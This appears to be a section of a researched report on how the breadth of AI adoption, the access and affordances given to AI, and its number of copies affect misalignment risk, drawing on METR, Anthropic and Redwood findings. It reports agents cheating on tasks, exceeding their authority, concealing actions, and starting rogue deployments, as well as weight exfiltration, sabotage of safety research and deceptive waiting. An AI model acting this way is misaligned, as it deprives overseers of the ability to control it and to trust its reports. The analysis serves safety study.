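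A person could also steal a model's weights, or the model could copy them to a machine outside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts both among the risks of internal use. To copy itself out, a model needs access to a machine that holds its weights, a network connection to the outside, and suitable hardware at the other end. It does not need outside users. A trillion parameters take up a terabyte even at one byte each, so a company that limits and monitors outgoing data has a fair chance of noticing the transfer. Theft by a person is misuse, but it also ends the developer's control. METR points out that even if a company stops selling a model and stops using it internally, it still faces the risk of theft for as long as it keeps the weights.

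The system could instead stay on the company's hardware and use it without permission. If it can start computing jobs, either directly or by exploiting a security flaw, it could run extra copies of itself on work that nobody assigned. This requires chips and credentials but no outside users. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR investigated internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

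Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists six pathways to harm, all of which could begin inside the company. The February report also listed the sabotage of research at other well-resourced AI developers and of decisions within major governments. Those two pathways require outside customers, but a handful of organisations might be enough, and they are the same kinds of organisation that the AI Futures Project singles out. Their use of a model would barely affect national adoption statistics.

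### How many copies a developer could run

A company that trusts an agent with its code will probably run many copies of it, and each may have the same access. Stix and colleagues consider a system whose only users are other AI systems. Adoption is usually measured by the number of human users, and such a system would have none, however many copies were running.

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argued in his 2022 blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, its developer can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had concentrated on systems far more intelligent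 than people.

Karnofsky assumes that a future human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. His figure for running the system is about a tenth of the central estimate in the study he draws on, although he says that using all of the study's central estimates would give even more copies.

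More modest assumptions give a much smaller number. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular model:

- **Training.** A developer uses 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its hardware therefore performs about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second.
- **Running one copy.** The model uses 10^12 parameters to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. At 50 tokens a second, one copy needs about 10^14 operations a second.
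- **Number of copies.** Dividing 5.8 × 10^19 by 10^14 gives roughly 580,000 copies.

This assumes that the hardware is as efficient at running the model as it was at training it. In practice it may be much less efficient, because a chip that generates text often has to wait for data from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, the developer could run 58,000 copies. The developer would also want most of its hardware for customers and for training the next model. If it set aside 1%, it could run 580 copies at the lower efficiency, each writing much faster than a person can type, at any hour.

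Both calculations assume that each copy takes the same computing power to run. Karnofsky's number is much larger because he assumes 2,000 times as much computing power for training. The result therefore depends heavily on how large future training runs become. None of these numbers measures how well the copies work, and 580 agents that cannot plan an experiment could not do the work of a research laboratory.

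This calculation does not include the number of customers. Public adoption still has some influence, because customers and investors who expect future customers pay for chips. If AI spreads slowly enough to disappoint those investors, developers will own fewer chips and can run fewer copies. But a developer that has bought chips to serve the public can reassign some of them to its own research without outside approval.

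In an appendix to the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky also considers slow adoption, imagining that people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power. He thinks this could be more dangerous in many ways, because a system that began to copy itself would find a lot of unused server space and few other AI systems competing for it. He uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single system might break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then make money and rent more servers.

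This reply works only if the spare computing power exists. In Karnofsky's scenario, people have plenty of suitable hardware and choose not to run much AI on it. If AI spreads slowly because few people want to pay for it, companies will build fewer of the expensive chips that frontier models need, and fewer machines will be able to run an escaped model. Slow adoption could make this danger larger or smaller, depending on why adoption is slow.

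### Why copies can fail together

Copies of a model start with the same weights, so a flaw in one is probably present in all of them. If a company hired 58,000 people instead, they would have different weaknesses and loyalties. A bribe that tempted one person would not tempt many of the others, and somebody might report it.

Shared blind spots matter when a company uses AI systems to check each other's work. Suppose one agent writes code, another reviews it, and each misses a certain kind of dangerous error 1% of the time. If their lapses are independent, both will miss the error about once in 10,000 cases. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, the reviewer may miss almost every error the writer misses, so about one in 100 will get through. The company can reduce the problem by using a different model as the reviewer, as long as it doesn't have the same blind spot.

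Having many copies can also help the developer find and fix a flaw. If 58,000 copies each do one task a day, a flaw that appears at random in one task in 10,000 will cause about six failures a day. A correction to the weights will reach every copy. Having many copies helps in this way only if people can recognise the failures and the failures are random. A flaw that depends on circumstances, such as an opportunity to act unobserved, may not appear in any copy until those circumstances arise, and may then appear in many copies at once.

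Copies may also change after the company has tested the model. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a model with largely benign tendencies could develop dangerous ones in use, and that these could spread from some instances to others. Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer's intentions. Tests before deployment could easily miss the dangerous tendencies, because they might begin only in rare conditions, perhaps when an instance receives an unusually ambitious task in the real world. Such a model would also need less skill than a deceptively aligned one, because it would have had nothing to hide from the testers.

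Redwood's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood interprets this as a stray character trait that spread during deployment. The example shows that a model's behaviour can change in use, but people noticed this change quickly because it happened in front of a huge audience. Far fewer people would see a similar change among agents inside a company.

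Redwood thought the dangerous version was quite unlikely with the models available when it wrote in 2026, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expected the risk to grow as models improve and as companies let them retain more from one task to the next. Of the company reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview discussed the spread of misalignment during use. Redwood largely agreed with that analysis but noted that Anthropic did not return to the subject in its overall risk assessment. If misalignment can spread in this way, a test at the start of deployment cannot show how the copies will behave months later.

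### What the argument takes for granted

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people consistently build AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities, and that these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He sets aside the question of why they would. His calculation therefore shows how much labour a misaligned system might command, but doesn't estimate how likely such a system is. The routes through a company's research rely on less extreme assumptions, but they also require a system that is misaligned and capable enough to do serious damage.

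METR found that the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when people or programs could easily check progress. The agents did significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions. A lasting rogue deployment or a long campaign of sabotage would require these abilities.

The risk from many copies also depends on how they are misaligned. METR reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. If a thousand copies each cheated on their own assignment, they could corrupt a great deal of research without sharing a goal or conspiring, much as a thousand dishonest employees might. To take control of the company, they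 would have to share a goal and keep pursuing it across many tasks.

Karnofsky has since treated coordination as a serious obstacle to an AI takeover. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guesses that many of the difficulties for AI systems attempting one would come from coordinating with each other, for instance across different companies. Copies inside one company can coordinate more easily because they share weights and often work on the same code, but their developer can also watch the channels through which they communicate. His 2022 essay had rejected the idea that rival AI systems would keep each other in check, arguing that the total number of AI systems matters if they are willing to cooperate against people. In the interview, he also considers the possibility that responsible companies could use their own AI systems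 to detect and counter rogue ones. If those systems do side with people, having many copies helps the defenders too.

He also suggests that a misaligned system's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong, like the deceptive robot that behaves well to win promotion. He imagines it waiting until it had extreme capabilities and had spread through the whole economy. Slow public adoption would lengthen that wait, but it would do little to delay a system that was waiting only for its developer to put it in charge of training the next model.

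## Which dimensions of deployment each side treats as decisive

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their critics that a misaligned system becomes dangerous by gaining power, but they disagree about how it would do so, and therefore about which of the five dimensions of deployment matter most. Neither side organizes its argument by these dimensions, and the critics do not all agree, so the table gives only the main positions.

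| Dimension | Narayanan and Kapoor | Critics | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of adoption | It grows slowly, which leaves time to correct failures. The most capable AI would also need feedback from real-world use. | It is a poor guide to risk, because only a few adopters matter. | Whether a developer can build a very capable system with few users |
| Access to systems and data | Early access is dangerous, but organisations usually wait for evidence of reliability. | Early access is dangerous, and AI companies have reasons to grant it. | Whether organisations will be cautious without outside pressure |
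| Affordances | People can and should keep them small. | People should keep them small, but a very capable system may gain more than anyone gave it. | How long the limits will hold as AI improves |
| Persistence | They say little about it directly. They expect agents that maximise one score over a long period to be ineffective. | It gives a system time to gather resources, hide or drift from the behaviour that testers saw. | Whether long-running agents will be competent |
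| Number of copies | Many copies are dangerous when much of society depends on one model. | Many copies are dangerous when one company runs them. | Whether to count copies across society or inside one company |

### Breadth as a source of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor think the breadth of deployment affects which AI systems can be developed, as well as how much time there is to respond. In the joint statement in Asterisk, they argue that "strong AGI" will not come out of a laboratory. The term means AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do nearly everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They think building such systems will require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit how fast they could arrive. If so, a company could not develop one in isolation and then run it with a handful of users, and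 slow diffusion would be linked to lower risk even if the company were careless about access.

The AI Futures Project replies that arguments of this kind assume AI will always need far more data than people do. Developers needed two decades to teach cars to drive, while teenagers learn in a few months of irregular practice. The Project sees no reason why AI should stay so far behind. It adds that a more efficient learner might learn a great deal from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. That source of data depends on wide use, however.

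Some feedback requires no outside users. A self-driving car has to go out on the road, but a system that writes code or looks for security flaws can test its work on the developer's own computers. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their newsletter post *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and had therefore underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. This matters for misalignment because a system that is good at breaking into computers can gain access that nobody gave it.

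Narayanan also told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that many bottlenecks lie between AI's capabilities and its effects, "both good and bad". He said this was especially true for anyone who wants to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful from it. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers skips that integration, so the bottlenecks are much better evidence about benefits than about harm.

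Neither side recommends slow diffusion as a safety measure. Narayanan and Kapoor predict it, but in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they want governments to help AI spread, for example by training workers and publishing government data. In the joint statement, both sides call diffusion generally good, partly because it teaches people about AI's weaknesses and lets defenders learn to use it. The safety measures both sides propose mostly concern access and affordances.

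### Who limits access and affordances

Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit what a model can access, even where more access might improve its judgement. A chatbot that could read a user's search history might better tell whether a suspicious request was malicious. They oppose this access because it breaks the principle of least privilege and gives attackers a new way to steal personal data. They also say that it, like developer-run "AI organizations", could increase an AI system's power. For work that requires superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they favour narrow automated tools for the fast parts, with people in charge of the whole.

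The critics could accept nearly all of this, but they doubted the prediction that organisations would behave this way without much outside pressure. In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how these companies govern themselves.

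This concession removes much of the disagreement about access inside AI companies. If developers do not routinely limit their own agents' access, somebody has to make them do it, however quickly the public adopts AI. The two sides still differ over how strong the limits must be. Kapoor and Narayanan expect additional spending on control to achieve more than additional spending on alignment. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's growing capabilities, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks it can only gain time.

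The critics favor much more drastic limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in a 2026 video, the United States and China agree to ban runaway improvement in AI and verify that both comply. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to spread power widely and make AI systems' actions reversible, but they oppose most restrictions on who can build powerful AI because such restrictions leave fewer people in control of it.

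### Persistence and copies

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows why persistence matters. The developers of Microsoft's Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, so they missed how it behaved in longer ones. An hour-long test can similarly miss how an agent behaves when it works for several days. Such an agent also has more time to act before a person looks at the result.

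In the joint statement, both sides predicted that AI would mostly remain a tool until strong AGI arrived, and that it would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. The second prediction looked doubtful within six months, after AI ran unsupervised for a long time in Google's operating-system experiment. AI might therefore work on its own for long enough to be hard to supervise while still well short of strong AGI.

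Both sides worry that copies of a model will share a flaw, but they focus on different copies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same vulnerability in all of them. They compare this to the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. This danger grows with adoption, and using a greater variety of models reduces it. The critics worry about copies that one developer runs on its own hardware, which public adoption affects only indirectly.

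Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and cautiously support open model releases, so that society does not depend on a few systems. They acknowledge that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed. Anyone with suitable hardware can run copies of an openly released model, and no company can switch them all off.

### What the joint statement covers

The joint statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where members of both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. In early September, Narayanan and Kapoor still devoted a section of their guide in AI as Normal Technology to why a "middle ground" with AI 2027 is hard to find. The statement appeared in Asterisk on 12 November. It lists predictions and policies that both sides can accept, without offering a compromise between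 the two worldviews.

The two sides agree only conditionally about very capable systems. The AI 2027 team accepts that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, though they add in a footnote that it might stop being normal somewhat earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all, and their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this. The three AI 2027 team members who signed had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 at the time.

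Three of the statement's recommendations apply to internal use, although it does not discuss that topic separately. It advises against letting AI control data centres or technology companies. It calls for independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during training as well as at the end. It also warns that rapid improvements in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and says companies should therefore promptly tell the public about new capabilities, safety incidents and the methods they use to control their models.

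These points leave out the arrangement an AI company is most likely to adopt first, which is an agent that writes training code under loose supervision. Such an agent does not control the company, and an auditor who examines the model may never see what permissions it has inside the company. The company might disclose everything the model can do without saying what it is allowed to do internally. Both sides' advice to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned would apply to this agent, but the signatories did not say how much access would be too much.

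### Four systems compared

The next table covers four kinds of system. The entries for the chatbot and the research agents describe typical arrangements, and particular products may differ.

| System | Breadth | Access | Affordances | Persistence | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot without tools | Millions of users | What users type | Text only | One conversation | Very many |
| Hospital prediction tool | Many hospitals | Patient records | Alerts to staff | Runs continuously but pursues no goal | One or a few per hospital |
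| Research agents in an AI company | One firm | Source code, experiments and perhaps model weights | Can edit code and start computing jobs | Hours or days | Hundreds or more |
| Unreleased model in a test | A few evaluators | A test machine, plus whatever the model can reach from it | Can run code and use some network connections | The length of the test | As many as the evaluators start |

The chatbot has by far the most users, and probably many copies, but each copy can only send text to one person. The copies cannot contact each other or carry a plan from one conversation to the next. Serious failures also tend to become public quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, Grok's "MechaHitler" episode lasted for hours before xAI briefly took Grok offline. When it returned, millions of people went on relying on it for facts. The failure came to light early, as Narayanan and Kapoor would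 expect, but users lost surprisingly little trust in the system.

Text from a chatbot can still do damage when someone with power trusts it. The AI Futures Project cites press reports that an AI model may have supplied the formula for the 2025 US tariffs, though the government denies this. It points out that a single staff member could have got the rates in one session with the model. Slower adoption would reduce this risk, because with fewer users it is less likely that one of them holds an important office.

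Epic's sepsis tool can read detailed patient records, but it can only raise an alert, which a doctor may ignore. Its failure was an ordinary error, but a misaligned tool would face the same restriction. Slow diffusion clearly helps here, because a hospital that waits to adopt the tool avoids the harm until somebody else has discovered the fault. Suppose a software update let the tool order antibiotics itself. This would sharply increase its affordances, because its mistakes would reach patients without a doctor's approval. The breadth of deployment, as measured by adoption figures, would stay the same, because the same hospitals would use the tool for the same patients.

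Breadth can also grow with little change in affordances. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That is fast adoption for a cautious profession, but a chatbot that comments on a treatment plan cannot carry it out.

The research agents are nearly the opposite of the chatbot, since only one firm uses them but they might be able to change the code that trains the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor have their own reasons to object to a large fleet of such agents, which could easily become one of the "AI organizations" they warn against. Market forces should discourage a company from using careless agents, because their failed experiments waste money, but not from using agents that sabotage safety research without being noticed.

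Both sides also agreed in the joint statement that automating part of AI research would not dramatically speed up the whole before strong AGI, because the remaining parts would limit the overall pace. If they are right, the main near-term danger from AI agents doing this research is sabotage or unauthorised use of the company's computers, rather than a sudden leap in capability.

An unreleased model has the fewest users, and its evaluators may intend to give it very little access, but it can exceed those limits, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did by a wide margin. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal-only research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Slow public adoption could not have restricted this model's access, because the public never had it.

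Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such cases expose a gap in their original essay, but they also see support for their view, because the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. That fits the expectation that failures will appear before they become catastrophic. However, this failure came to light without any gradual public adoption, so it does not show that slow diffusion provides the warning.

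### When slow diffusion would limit the risk

Slow diffusion would do most to limit misalignment risk if AI systems gained access only as organizations adopted them. Access roughly follows adoption when hospitals buy a product one at a time, since each hospital decides what the product may reach. But a developer can give its own agents wide access before anyone else can use them, and some agents may be able to break into systems whose owners never adopted them.

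For slow adoption to limit risk, failures would also have to appear early, while the system is doing low-stakes work. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice minor failures, such as a robot stealing paperclips, but a deceptive system might still give them no warning.

No single organisation could hold enough power for one failure to become a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI accidents to accidents at nuclear power stations, where the country that neglects safety suffers most of the harm. If 10,000 organisations use AI agents, each with a 1% chance per year of a serious failure, and every failure stays local, society can expect about 100 failures a year. Slower adoption that halved the number of organisations would halve the expected number of failures.

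Suppose that five of these organisations are AI developers, and that a serious failure at any one of them would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. It remains 4.9% if the number of other organisations falls to 5,000, or even to zero. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how slow diffusion could prevent many small failures without changing the chance of a catastrophe.

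Breadth of deployment would matter again if agents in many organisations could act together. A thousand agents that could each stop payments at one firm might together do what none could do alone, and slower adoption would mean fewer such agents. Decentralisation, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, would help keep power from concentrating in one place. But training a frontier model already concentrates chips, code and weights in one company before anyone outside adopts the model.

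## How fast AI spreads outside and inside the companies that build it

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that organisations will be slow to give AI consequential work, because it first has to earn their trust. Figures from 2025 and 2026 can only partly test this prediction, because most of them count people or firms rather than measure what organisations allow AI systems to do.

### Users, hours and influence

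About 22% of US firms were using AI in July 2026, according to the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. ChatGPT reportedly had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September. These figures measure different things, so adoption looks slow by the first and very fast by the second. The Census figure counts each firm once, whatever its size, and a firm may not know that an employee uses a chatbot privately. The ChatGPT figure includes people who use it only for help with homework or recipes.

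Neither figure measures how intensively people use AI. An office where 100 people each ask a chatbot one question a week has 20 times as many users as an office where five programmers leave agents running all day. But the programmers have handed over far more work, and their agents can change files and run programs.

Within two years of its first mass-market product, generative AI had reached twice the share of US adults that personal computers reached within three years. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this comparison ignores how many hours people spend with each technology, and that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot.

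The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure too, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon has changed how people shop. It suggests that the simplest measure might be how much people will pay for AI, which it says is growing fast by historical standards. Neither hours nor spending measures how much access AI systems are given, which matters for misalignment risk.

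Its main objection is that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Besides doctors who consult ChatGPT, it cites lawyers and programmers. One 2024 study found that AI use among lawyers had jumped from 19% to 79% in a year, and 62% of programmers told the website Stack Overflow that they already used AI to help them code. These figures are also headcounts, so they have the same weakness as the Census figure. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that AI already wrote 30% of the company's code. His claim is more informative because it describes a share of the work.

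The AI Futures Project also notes that people often use AI at work against company policy, so doctors are not the only workers who bypass their organisation's checks by using it privately. Whether this undermines the protection from slow adoption depends on the harm. A cautious hospital can protect its own patients from a bad prediction tool even if other hospitals are reckless, but it can't protect them in the same way from a catastrophe that starts at an aggressive adopter and spreads.

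### The heaviest users

Agents, which act as well as advise, have spread much less evenly than chatbots. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with its coding agent and its public programming interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file or running a program) that agents made through the public interface. Other industries had barely begun to use agents.

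Some programmers no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026) ran a productivity experiment that required open-source developers to do half their work without it. Although METR paid them $50 an hour and let them choose their own tasks, a growing share said they would not want to take part under that requirement. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment was therefore losing the developers and tasks that AI probably helped most.

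METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much they think they gain from AI. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The survey does not describe the staff of the four AI companies that METR investigated separately during some of the same weeks.

METR asked about speed and value separately. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard may save days on something that hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. With one wording, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

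These estimates are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may well have been unusually keen on AI. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the new survey. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

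The survey is reasonable evidence that many technical workers rely heavily on AI, but only weak evidence about how much it helps them. METR also asked respondents which permissions they gave their agents, and whether an agent had ever done something harmful and tried to hide it. Those answers would be a better test of whether trust in agents is earned, but METR lacked the capacity to analyse them for its first report.

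Poor reliability may help explain why adoption outside software has been slower. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) describes a November test in which the research organisation gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees. This is the capability-reliability gap that Narayanan and Kapoor described, and it gives an ordinary employer good reason to wait.

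### What Anthropic reports about itself

AI companies have not waited to use AI themselves. The table gives figures that Anthropic has published about its own use of its model Claude. The first three come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the other two come from a September 2026 post that Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*.

| Self-reported measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
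| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80% in May |
| Code merged per engineer per day | The 2024 level | 8 times that level in the second quarter |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months before | 76% in May |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February | 26% in August |
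| Agents doing research and engineering at any one time | No figure | About 30,000 in August |

Merged code is code the company has accepted into its main codebase. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from figures that make Claude look useful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also urging the industry to slow down when the September figures came out, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Evidence of rapid automation supported his case.

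Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The success rate comes from another copy of Claude, which judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent had clearly done the job without needing correction. An agent that concealed a failure from the judge would raise the success rate.

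In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research also doubted the estimate in its response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and called for better measurements. At about the same time, METR's respondents reported a fairly similar threefold increase in speed, though the questions differed. If both groups exaggerate to a similar degree, heavy users elsewhere may be much closer to Anthropic's researchers than to the typical US firm.

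The 26% figure comes from a scale devised by Epoch AI, which Anthropic uses to rate its work from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, Claude "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or higher, and none had reached level 5. The ratings draw on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The ratings measure how much of the work Claude does but not what could go wrong, since Claude might "lead" both the redesign of a chart and the testing of the next model.

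About 30,000 agents working at any one time, day and night, would work roughly 5 million hours a week (30,000 × 168), as many as 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, and some agents may spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. But the Census Bureau's survey would count all this as one firm using AI. Thirty thousand agents is also about 50 times the 580 copies that a developer could run in the more cautious of the illustrative calculations above, although these agents may not all use the same model.

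In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. The company chose a flattering example, but it shows an engineer giving an agent access to important systems during an emergency, when there is little time for caution.

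### METR's investigation of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, gave outsiders their first systematic look at such arrangements. It covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the release of specific non-public information, it wrote a public report on all four.

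METR assessed companies rather than individual models, so it could repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a product launch. It asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information from the companies. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that agents could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for, use it to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight.

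Most of the evidence on motive came from cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model had to use an older AI model, but the account for it had no credit left. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer checked only the answers, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent might take extra computing power for the same reason, to finish its task.

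METR also collected incidents of agents overstepping their instructions or concealing what they had done, drawing on public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests. These incidents show what kinds of misbehaviour occur but can't show how common they are, because nobody records the millions of uneventful sessions in the same way.

80,000 Hours explains that an agent working for an employee can usually use that employee's normal tools, including those that start computing jobs. This is the most important finding on opportunity for the earned-trust argument, because the employee may have earned this access over several years, while a new model that replaces an old one presumably gets it on its first day. The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and it had weaknesses.

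METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. This was in large part because they had poor strategic judgement. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Opus 4.7, which had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four attempts.

The 80,000 Hours summary goes somewhat further than METR's. It leaves out the word "plausibly" and describes the models as able to start small rogue deployments in pursuit of "their own independent goals". However, most of the evidence it describes is about agents breaking rules to complete assigned work.

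The four companies could also influence what the public learned. They had no right to approve the final report, but each could have withdrawn silently before releasing any information. METR removed some supporting details at their request without saying so in the text, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of these decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of these arrangements gave it a reason to exaggerate the danger. Companies that did not take part may have weaker controls. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights and that, as far as it knew, xAI and DeepSeek had no such protection.

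### Assessments later in 2026

The four-company assessment ended about four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The reviews it published that autumn covered only Anthropic, and how much METR could see varied greatly from one review to another.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own August report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. The review checked Anthropic's reasoning but could not show whether the company had described its systems accurately.

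METR received a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A companion assessment estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. The public could not check much of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk were redacted. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR thought the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

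Globaia also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusions on the subject. According to Raj, Anthropic had said in September that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Without the check, that figure rests only on Anthropic's own statement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models are becoming harder to assess.

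### Whether AI research is a safety-critical use

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have the worst consequences. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude went from writing almost none of the company's code to writing most of it in about 15 months, and from leading almost none of its research to leading a quarter of it in six months. These figures are strong evidence against the prediction if AI research is one of the areas it covers. If it isn't, the prediction could still be right, but it would leave out the activity that most worries Narayanan and Kapoor's critics.

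AI research can be safety-critical even though a failed experiment rarely injures anyone immediately. An error in a bridge's design hurts nobody until the bridge opens, but people still regard the structural calculations as safety-critical because later users depend on them. Similarly, a sabotaged safety experiment would do its damage only when somebody relied on the results.

This argument applies to some tasks in an AI company more than others. An agent that starts large training runs without supervision, or decides whether a new model is safe, is doing much more consequential work than one that does ordinary office tasks, such as tidying up a chart in a sealed environment for an employee who checks the result. Anthropic's figures combine these kinds of work, so they cannot show how much safety-critical work the company has handed over to AI.

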